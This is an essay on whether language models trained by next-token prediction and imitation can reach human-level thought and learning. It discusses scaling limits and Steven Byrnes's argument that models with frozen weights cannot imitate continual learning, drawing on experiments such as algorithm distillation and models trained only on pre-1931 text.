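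PulseAugur's *Paper questions next-token prediction utility in language models*, an AI-written summary of a research paper, makes the related claim that text is an adequate basis for prediction only if it is a *sufficient statistic* for the writer's intentions, goals and circumstances. This means that once a model has the text, learning what the writer was trying to do would not change its predictions. A private diary rarely meets this condition, but a long technical manual may come close.

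The argument also assumes that a model will learn the process that produced the text instead of memorising the text itself. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains why it might. He pictures a large network as containing many smaller models that compete to explain the data. Those that memorise learn fastest. The space needed for a general method of addition could probably hold tens of thousands of memorised sums, enough for every pair of numbers below 100. But a table covering the 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000 would be far too large. Gwern concludes that, after enough examples, the simplest accurate model of arithmetic "just is arithmetic".

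This is plausible for arithmetic, where the rule is short and the examples are endless. But it can fail even when a short rule exists. In the orbit studies, a network predicted planetary positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. Gwern himself seems to have become less confident about current models. According to Sean Goedecke, Gwern now argues that language models generalise worse than people because they have not "grokked" their main subjects, meaning that training stopped before they moved from memorising to a general rule.

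### How near the minimum models can get

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling* proposes that the divergence shrinks as a power of the model's size N and the amount of data D:

divergence ≈ max(A N^−α, B D^−β)

where A, B, α and β are constants. Because the larger of the two terms decides the result, there is no benefit in increasing one resource far beyond the other. If both exponents were 0.3, halving the divergence would take ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. Removing 90% of it would take about 2,000 times as much of each, and the supply of human writing is finite.

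*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports evidence that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the power law predicts. Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, only one of three components of the loss shrank predictably, and that component made up a smaller share of the loss in larger models.

Khurram Javed, who works with Richard Sutton, gives a more general reason why perfect prediction may be impossible. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, because they would be equally complex. The world contains many minds, so any one mind has to rely on rough approximations. This counts against a perfect predictor of everything people do, but less against a predictor of text, which doesn't have to account for what people never write down.

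None of this rules out human-level competence, because people are far from perfect predictors of text themselves. A model could match their thinking well before its prediction error reached the minimum, but the argument doesn't show when. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a reply to Gwern and others on the forum LessWrong, objects that a result about the limit doesn't show whether the next affordable model will be much cleverer, and that enthusiasts expected this only because GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Later models have added many more comparisons, but extrapolating from them is a different argument from the one about perfect prediction.

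Sutskever's expectations have changed. In 2023 he already thought the current approach was probably not quite the one that would lead to human-level AI. In November 2025, he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", though he still described pretraining data as the world projected by people onto text. He didn't believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he was unsure whether pretraining could supply something like the emotions that help people judge whether a decision is going well. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing.

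### Rare words that decide the answer

A model's average loss can be close to the minimum even when its loss on the most important tokens is much higher than it could be. Suppose one token in 10,000 is decisive, such as the step that makes a proof work, and a weak model gives it a probability of 0.01 while a strong model gives it 0.5. The strong model produces the step in half of its attempts, compared with one in a hundred for the weak model. The weak model's extra loss on that token is log(0.5/0.01) = 3.9 nats, or about 0.0004 nats per token when averaged over the whole text.

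A model could make the same gain by raising the probability it assigns to a word that makes up 1% of all text from 0.50 to 0.52. The average loss can therefore fall by the same amount whether the model learns to find proofs or gets slightly better at guessing "of".

However, the model still learns from the decisive tokens. At this rate, fifteen trillion tokens would include 1.5 billion of them, and the model gets a large correction whenever it gives one a low probability. The problem is using the average loss to judge how close a model is to human thought. According to a comment in the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's*, scores on a standard collection of text don't explain why a model with a loss of 0.80 bits per character is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless.

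*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that average loss discards information about what a model can do. Its network for predicting how well models will do on 66 tasks was more accurate than similar networks given only the average loss or no loss information. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* also suggests that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable, because the last few tokens a model gets wrong may be the ones that matter.

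### Whether the predictor would think as people do

A perfect loss would determine the probabilities a model gives but not how it computes them, as Block's lookup machine and the copied skull image illustrate.

In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever's case for a human-like process depends mostly on an extra assumption, that biological neurons may not be very different from artificial ones. If so, he argues, a large network that guesses the next word very well may not be so different from a person speaking. Without that assumption, accurate prediction is evidence that a model has the information people use, but hardly any evidence of how the model uses it.

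Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion. If predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person, he would be surprised if models ended up doing it by thinking as people do. He compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone she knows well. She can guess which errors he will make and perform them without being as prone to error herself. Similarly, a model could compute the correct answer, 45, by a method no school teaches, and still predict that a pupil will write 35.

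A system trained only to predict might still be able to think. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. If that theory is right, people also get their model of the world from prediction. But they predict sights and sounds as well as words, and systems trained in similar ways may still work differently.

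### Whether text is the right thing to predict

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn, thinks it is a mistake to look for a mind in a language model. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, which she co-wrote, calls such models cultural technologies and "efficient and powerful imitation engines". According to Metacast's *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, a later *Science* article by Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans groups them with writing, as tools for organising and passing on what people know. Gopnik still held this view in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025.

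Her reason is that imitation is only half of human intelligence, and the other half is finding out something new. She told the Templeton Foundation that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" in situations that call for a new idea, adults are less good, and large models are "terrible."

A defender of the argument can reply that the text also contains people's discoveries, which a perfect predictor would have to anticipate. But a model that fails to anticipate them has only slightly higher prediction error, because discoveries are among the rarest decisive tokens. Gopnik's "terrible" now looks out of date for the strongest systems, given GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, though those scores do not come from imitation alone.

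Yann LeCun accepts that prediction is central, and Gwern borrows his image of intelligence as a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. But LeCun disagrees about what a system should predict. He doubts that generating text one token at a time can lead to human-level intelligence, partly because of the compounding errors discussed earlier, and he favours systems that learn about the physical world from video and other sensory data.

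Sutskever answers this kind of objection by arguing that text does carry information about colour, but less efficiently than vision. A person, who takes in perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, needs eyes to learn about colour, whereas a model can learn much of it from trillions of words. This works well for colours because people constantly compare them in writing, but learning the force needed to grip a wet cup, which people seldom describe, may take an impractical amount of text.

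In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton objected that language models predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. He said they are never surprised in a meaningful way, because they make no adjustment whatever someone says in reply. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting tokens as a goal, because the predictions have no influence on which tokens arrive.

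Patel replied that a model trained on next-token prediction does exactly this when it predicts a token and then updates on the surprise. He is right about training, but the update concerns what a document says next, and how much that reveals about the world depends on the document. If a paper describes an experiment and then its result, a model that predicts the result is predicting what happened, or at least what the scientists reported, so Sutton's distinction is too sharp. Still, a model in pretraining doesn't choose the experiment, so it can't test its least certain explanation.

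In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel accepted several of Sutton's criticisms, including the models' dependence on human data and their inability to keep learning. But he argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, where each episode lasts one token. That describes the form fairly, but each episode rewards the model for agreeing with a person, so it doesn't supply the kind of goal Sutton wants. Patel also repeated his practical argument from the interview that imitation prepares models to learn from experience. He compared it to fossil fuels, which were not a dead end for civilisation just because they are not renewable. He expects that if language models reach human-level AI first, the systems they build next will follow Sutton's vision.

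By 2026 Sutton had become more generous about what language models have achieved, though his main view hadn't changed. In 2025 he had called language "a small veneer on the surface" of intelligence. On Sequoia Capital's podcast he now put it at 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. He called the models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, but complained that people treat that part of intelligence as the whole. Javed, his co-founder at a new company called Oak Lab, said that they don't object to any amount of pretraining, and that their big disagreement with the rest of the field is over developers not letting the model learn afterward.

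## Whether imitation can reproduce the way people learn

One possible answer to Javed and Sutton's complaint about frozen models is that learning is also something people do, so a good enough imitator of people might imitate that too. In 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that it can't. His argument has four premises:

1. Human learning makes lasting changes to the brain, through a very large number of steps that build on one another.
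2. When training ends, an imitator's weights are frozen, and only its activations change in use.
3. To imitate a person who is learning, it would have to simulate a second large learning algorithm, hers, inside its activations.
4. No practical network can do that over long periods.

Byrnes uses "learning" to mean more than remembering facts. Someone who spends 20 years in a career acquires new concepts, builds others on top of them, and works out things that nobody showed her. Byrnes says no set of notes could let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the possibility that longer inputs could solve continual learning. Byrnes thinks people who expect this are treating continual learning as a problem of losing track of information.

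### The imitator of a game-playing agent

Byrnes's main example replaces the person with a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. The network starts with random weights and gradually improves at Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A transformer trains on a million steps of this play and learns to predict each next move. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it continue playing by itself.

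The original network would keep improving, because its weights keep changing. Byrnes does not think the transformer would also improve over the next ten million moves to the point of playing in ways it had never seen, even if its input could hold all those moves. In his view, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm has learned after millions of steps is to run it for that long. A developer who does that is no longer relying on imitation.

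He would give a different answer for an ideal imitator. *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method that searches every computable explanation of its data, would eventually find the deep Q network's own program and run it. But no real computer can carry out this method. Training a transformer searches only what a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and finds an approximation.

The same applies to a person, whom Byrnes calls Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, because its training data includes text by people at both stages. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning that happens during that month, at least in a way that would also work for someone who spends years building a field absent from the training data.

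He says his conclusion does not imply that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He also allows that future models might match anything a group of human geniuses could work out in one minute, because a minute is too short for people to form new concepts. His argument does not cover systems in which some other procedure keeps updating the weights.

### How much learning fits into activations

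A network with frozen weights can do some learning. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of a simplified transformer can do the equivalent of one step of gradient descent. Take a model that predicts y as w × x, starts with w = 0, and has a few examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) in its input. One step of size η on the squared error, with the usual factor of one half, gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

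The prediction is a sum over the earlier examples, each weighted by how well it matches the new one. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, can compute this sum without changing any of the model's weights. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3, but the right answer is 6. A second layer can take another step and bring the prediction to 4.5, and a third can bring it to 5.25.

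Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a network with 100 layers can take only about 100 such steps for each token, no matter how long its input is. The deep Q network took a million such steps.

One reader of Byrnes's argument made this point about depth and concluded that the obstacle is the transformer rather than imitation. A recurrent network, which carries a running state from one token to the next, has no such limit. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could, in principle, store another network's weights there and update them as it reads. He does not believe that training would ever produce this solution, or that it would run efficiently enough to be practical, but he gives no calculation. His fourth premise is therefore a judgement about what training can produce, and a better architecture could make it false.

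### Written notes and stored activations

A transformer can take far more than 100 steps in sequence when it generates text, because each token it writes becomes input to the first layer. At 100 steps per token, 10,000 tokens allow up to a million steps. One reader therefore argued that a model could learn by leaving notes for itself, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write useful ones.

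Byrnes replies that the notes are just more text. If the model lacks a concept, it has to interpret its own note about that concept from scratch for every token it produces, using the same weights with which it failed to understand the textbook. Notes help a person because studying has changed her by the time she rereads them. Before she began studying, she would not have understood them any better than the textbook.

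The reply is convincing if working out a concept takes more steps than the network has layers, but less so if a well-written note can reduce the number of steps, as a good teacher's explanation does.

Text also limits how much information a model can pass from its last layers back to its first. In a standard transformer, that information can travel only through the chosen token, and choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. The 2013 deep Q network had several hundred thousand weights. At roughly one token per weight, writing out a new set after each of a million updates would take hundreds of billions of tokens. This rules out only an exact simulation, since a model might learn just as well by a method that needs fewer tokens.

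The same reader also pointed to the activations that a transformer stores for every earlier token. Once the model has written a clear explanation of a matrix, its early layers can process the explanation and store the result, which the model can then use when processing later tokens. The reader argued that, for predicting the next token, this is not very different from a change in the weights.

Byrnes objected that the stored results are available only at the depth where the network computed them. If it takes 20 layers to work out what a matrix is, a later token can use that result only from about layer 21 onwards, and has only the remaining layers to build on it. The reader accepted this but thought written explanations could get around it by turning a late result into input the early layers can use. They ended up disagreeing over whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model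 well enough within one pass through its layers. The reader still found this plausible for a near-future model, though less so than at the start, and agreed that current models are bad at it.

### Whether useful work needs new concepts

The reader also questions how much the argument matters, even if it is correct. Models have already learned the well-developed concepts of statistics, machine learning and software engineering, so automating AI research might need very little new conceptual learning.

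Byrnes takes a similar view of software. Another reader suggested that his argument, if made ten years ago, would have ruled out imitating eight hours of an expert's work, including getting to know an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning. He says someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he equates to a century of reading around the clock, could do such a job just by recombining what she already knew.

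With this answer, his claim still stands, but it matters less. If eight hours of expert programming needs no learning in his sense, much other skilled work may not need it either, and a system could meet the standard of competence there without meeting the standard of learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the field's history, similarly notes that a mathematician may learn a new area more efficiently than a language model does, but that the model may still find new results there, as the mathematics of 2026 suggests.

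### Algorithm distillation

Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind published what looks like a direct counterexample in 2022. Their method, *algorithm distillation*, has three steps:

1. Train many agents by reinforcement learning, each on its own version of a task, and record everything they do from their first clumsy attempts to their last good ones.
2. Train a transformer to predict the next action from long stretches of these records, each covering several attempts.
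3. Freeze the transformer and give it a new version of the task, with its own attempts and rewards accumulating in its input.

Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm. In one task, an agent moves around a dark room of 9 × 9 squares and senses only its own position. One square gives a reward, and its location differs in each version of the task. A harder task hides both a key and a door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 versions. On new versions, the transformer's scores rose from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights, and they rose faster than the original algorithm's scores. Laskin and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm by imitation.

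Critics reply that the versions of the task are so alike that a much simpler skill would produce the same learning curve. A model that has learned to search the room and return to wherever it found the reward will also improve from one attempt to the next. In the simpler task, the only thing left to learn is which of 81 squares holds the reward, about six bits of information, whereas a deep Q network has to learn an entire game.

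Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take an hour and 20 tries to beat a powerful enemy in a video game, then beating it yourself on your second try. You have learned the enemy's weak point from your friend, which is different from learning how to learn. To tell the two apart, he proposes ending the training records while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the imitator goes on to exceed the best score in them, as the teacher would have.

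Later work has tried to make the tasks less alike. One project trained an imitator on a single task but randomly scrambled the observations and the controls, so it could not rely on familiar ones. A reader offered this as a counterexample because one graph showed the imitator far outperforming its teacher. Byrnes pointed out that the graph covered only the teacher's first 31 attempts, and that the imitator had probably also trained on later, better ones. The reader agreed that he had misread the graph.

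Another system, OmniRL, trained on many randomly generated environments and then improved with practice in quite different ones. It did so only where observations and actions came from a fixed list, and it did not beat good agents trained directly on those tasks. This is better evidence that a general way of learning can carry over, because the new environments did not share a single hidden rule. OmniRL's improvement was still less open-ended than the kind Byrnes has in mind.

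A third reader ran a small experiment of his own. He trained a recurrent network to imitate UCB, a simple method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates. UCB plays the machine with the highest value of

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays so far and n is the number on that machine. Suppose that machine A has paid out on 5 of 8 plays and machine B on neither of 2. The values are 1.38 and 1.52, so UCB tries B again, because two plays are too few to dismiss it. The reader trained the imitator on runs of 50 plays, and he reports that it went on learning successfully up to the 100th.

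Nobody has checked this informal test, but its result is believable. UCB only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which a small network can store in its state. An imitator can therefore copy a learning algorithm if the algorithm is small enough. Byrnes's argument depends on human learning being far too large to copy this way.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment to show what he thinks is missing. A developer trains a language model on data stripped of linear algebra and everything derived from it. She then puts a shelf of linear algebra textbooks into the model's input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not develop the subject further or answer difficult questions that go beyond the books.

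He gives the reason that the subject's concepts depend on one another, so almost every sentence in the books is "gobbledygook" to a newcomer. Take the statement that (1, 1) is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 3, of the matrix whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2). It means that multiplying (1, 1) by the matrix only stretches it to three times its length:

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 1 × 1 + 2 × 1) = (3, 3)

A model could probably do this calculation by following the worked examples in the book. If it had to multiply by the same matrix ten times, it could do the multiplications one by one. Someone who has grasped the concept sees that each multiplication triples both numbers, so both end up as 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A decent textbook explains this shortcut too, so a fair test would need questions several steps beyond it.

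It would also need a human comparison. One reader objected that an ordinary person would have the same trouble with a textbook from an entirely new science. Byrnes agrees that the person couldn't use it immediately, but says they could after weeks or months of study. The model should therefore be compared with students who have the same books, the same earlier schooling and a term to study. If it failed only on questions that the students also failed, Byrnes's prediction would be much weaker.

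He expects the model to fail just as badly even if its input also included the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped to invent the subject in the nineteenth century. His claim is therefore stronger than saying that models lack examples of people learning, because in that case the notes should help.

Nobody has run the experiment. Filtering linear algebra out of the training data would alone be difficult, because physics, statistics and computer graphics all use it. Researchers have, however, run several tests that resemble parts of the experiment.

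### Models from before 1931

Training a model only on text from before a certain date excludes later subjects without anyone having to search for them. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its training data should contain nothing about digital computers. The team gave models of this kind several example functions in Python, then asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem.

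The old-text models did much worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code. The old-text models improved slowly as they grew, but every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the input included a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "tea" becomes "yjf". The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

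These poor results look like what Byrnes would predict, but they could have other causes. The model's training text comes from error-prone scans of old books. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional scans achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The filtering was also imperfect, since talkie learned about the United Nations. Most importantly, the test supplied only a handful of functions, not a whole textbook. A closer match to the thought experiment would put an entire Python course into one copy's input, train a second copy on the same course, and compare the two.

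Even choosing the questions is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cut-off and warns that modern benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model reasons poorly or is unfamiliar with modern language.

### New numbers, languages and laws of physics

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld the number zero from networks the size of GPT-2. They trained the networks on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, in which the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of larger answers. The networks learned these sums but did not generalise to problems such as 3 − 3, however long they trained. Pretraining on English text did not change this, and two open models with a billion weights did no better.

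The team then mixed some problems containing zero into the training data. With 64 of them, a network pretrained on text without numerals or mathematical symbols solved over 60% of new problems containing zero, and with 1,024 it solved over 90%. A network without that pretraining needed about twice as many examples to do as well. Pretraining on ordinary language evidently helped the network learn a mathematical concept, but only once further training could change the weights.

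The result fits Byrnes's view that new concepts have to get into the weights, but it doesn't test his claim about inputs, because the networks weren't given the zero problems as examples to read before answering and couldn't write out any reasoning. The difficulty may also not be specific to zero. When Zeng and colleagues withheld other digits, nine was also hard, while digits in the middle of the range were easier. They suggest that the networks handle a missing number better when it falls between familiar numbers than when it falls outside the familiar range.

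Learning a rare language is probably the closest existing test of whether a model can learn from a textbook in its input. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and example sentences. Google reported that the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations. A model that knows hundreds of languages also already has the concepts of a verb and a plural, so it doesn't need to learn them from the book.

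Invented physics can test whether a model follows new rules that conflict with its training. In 2026, researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro work in a world where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. In that world, a push of 10 newtons keeps a 2-kilogram cart moving at a steady 5 metres per second, and the cart stops as soon as the push does. Under ordinary physics without friction, the same push would accelerate the cart from rest to 15 metres per second in three seconds, and the cart would keep moving at that speed if the push then stopped.

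The models passed 6 of 15 trials in this world, 6 of 15 under Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. In that last world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When a trial contained an earlier mistake, the model missed it at least two-thirds of the time when reviewing its own work. The pass rates are approximate because other AI models judged the trials, and their reliability varied between worlds.

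Byrnes says that language models slip back into familiar concepts when work becomes sufficiently new. But these tests used models from the first half of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's later scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model with frozen weights can pick up new rules within a session. However, the ARC environments are short games, so they give a model little chance to build a series of concepts in which each depends on the last.

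### Systems that keep changing their weights

Byrnes's argument is about a network that has stopped training. Many proposed systems contain such a network but add something that changes it.

| System | What lasts from one task to the next | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen imitator with a long input | Nothing, once the input is cleared | Yes |
| Frozen imitator that keeps notes or a database | Text | Yes, in Byrnes's view |
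| Imitator that its developers retrain on new material | Changes to the weights | No |
| Imitator that trains on its own work | Changes to the weights | No, though Byrnes doubts that it would get far |

Coding agents already keep notes between sessions, which puts them in the second row. Cursor, which makes programming software, has gone further and updated its Composer model as often as every five hours, using reinforcement learning on records of real use.

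Frequent retraining has a well-known danger. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills when a network trains on something new, as when Lehman and Stanley's copied skull lost its face while it practised opening its mouth. One family of remedies makes it costly to change the weights that old skills depend on:

loss = loss on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ measures how much earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.5 if its importance is 10, but 0.025 if its importance is 0.1. Training on the new task therefore mostly changes weights that matter little to the earlier ones. Another remedy is to keep mixing old examples into the new training data.

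*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has become a smaller problem than researchers expected. Larger networks and pretrained networks both forget less, which allows developers to put a model through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in sequence. The essay argues that the biggest remaining gap is in *cumulative* learning, in which each new skill makes the next one easier to learn, as it does for a mathematician who already knows hundreds of concepts. Byrnes describes much the same thing as a growing tower of knowledge. Research has been slow to address this gap, partly because most of it has taught classifiers to recognise additional categories, a focus that *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) criticises.

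Some of the newer methods move what a model has read into its weights, and they use imitation to do it. In *context distillation*, the teacher is the model with a document in its input, and the student is the same model without it. Training minimises

KL(p(answer | document, question) ‖ p_new(answer | question))

Suppose the document is a kettle's manual and the question is how to reset the kettle. The model gives the right answer a probability of 90% with the manual and 2% without it. If we group all the other answers together, the mismatch is 3.2 nats, and training reduces it until the model can answer without the manual.

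Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, tries to skip the training run. A second network reads a document and outputs a small correction to the model's weights, of the kind that turned Llama into Centaur. One reader of Byrnes's argument cited it as a sign that language models are catching up with people in continual learning. Byrnes doesn't think it qualifies, because his standard requires new ways of understanding the world, not just new information.

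Context distillation can pass on only what the model could do with the document in its input. If a model can't use a linear algebra textbook in its input, distilling its attempts won't help. But a developer could train the model one chapter at a time. The model might understand enough of the chapter on matrices to do the exercises, check its answers and train on the correct ones. It would then begin the chapter on eigenvectors with matrices already in its weights. Byrnes's point about rereading notes with unchanged weights would not apply, because the weights would have changed between chapters. Whether a model could learn a whole subject this way is an open question, and models like talkie would be good for testing it.

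Imitation could even help choose the learning algorithm. Another researcher suggested starting with a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings, then training the settings so that the resulting learner develops over time as a person does. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, but he doubts it is practical because of the size of the search. He estimates that even ambitious searches for learning algorithms have explored spaces described by about 100 bits, far less than the information in a learning algorithm's source code.

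Byrnes also expects that a closed group of language models, training on their own output without human help, could not invent useful new concepts and get them into their own weights. His main argument does not establish this. A reader disagreed, citing a recent system that made progress in mathematics in a way that seemed to resemble how people do it. Byrnes answered that the system relied on the proof checker Lean to check which proofs were valid, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. When pressed on why this kind of training could not work, he declined to argue further and wrote that time would tell.
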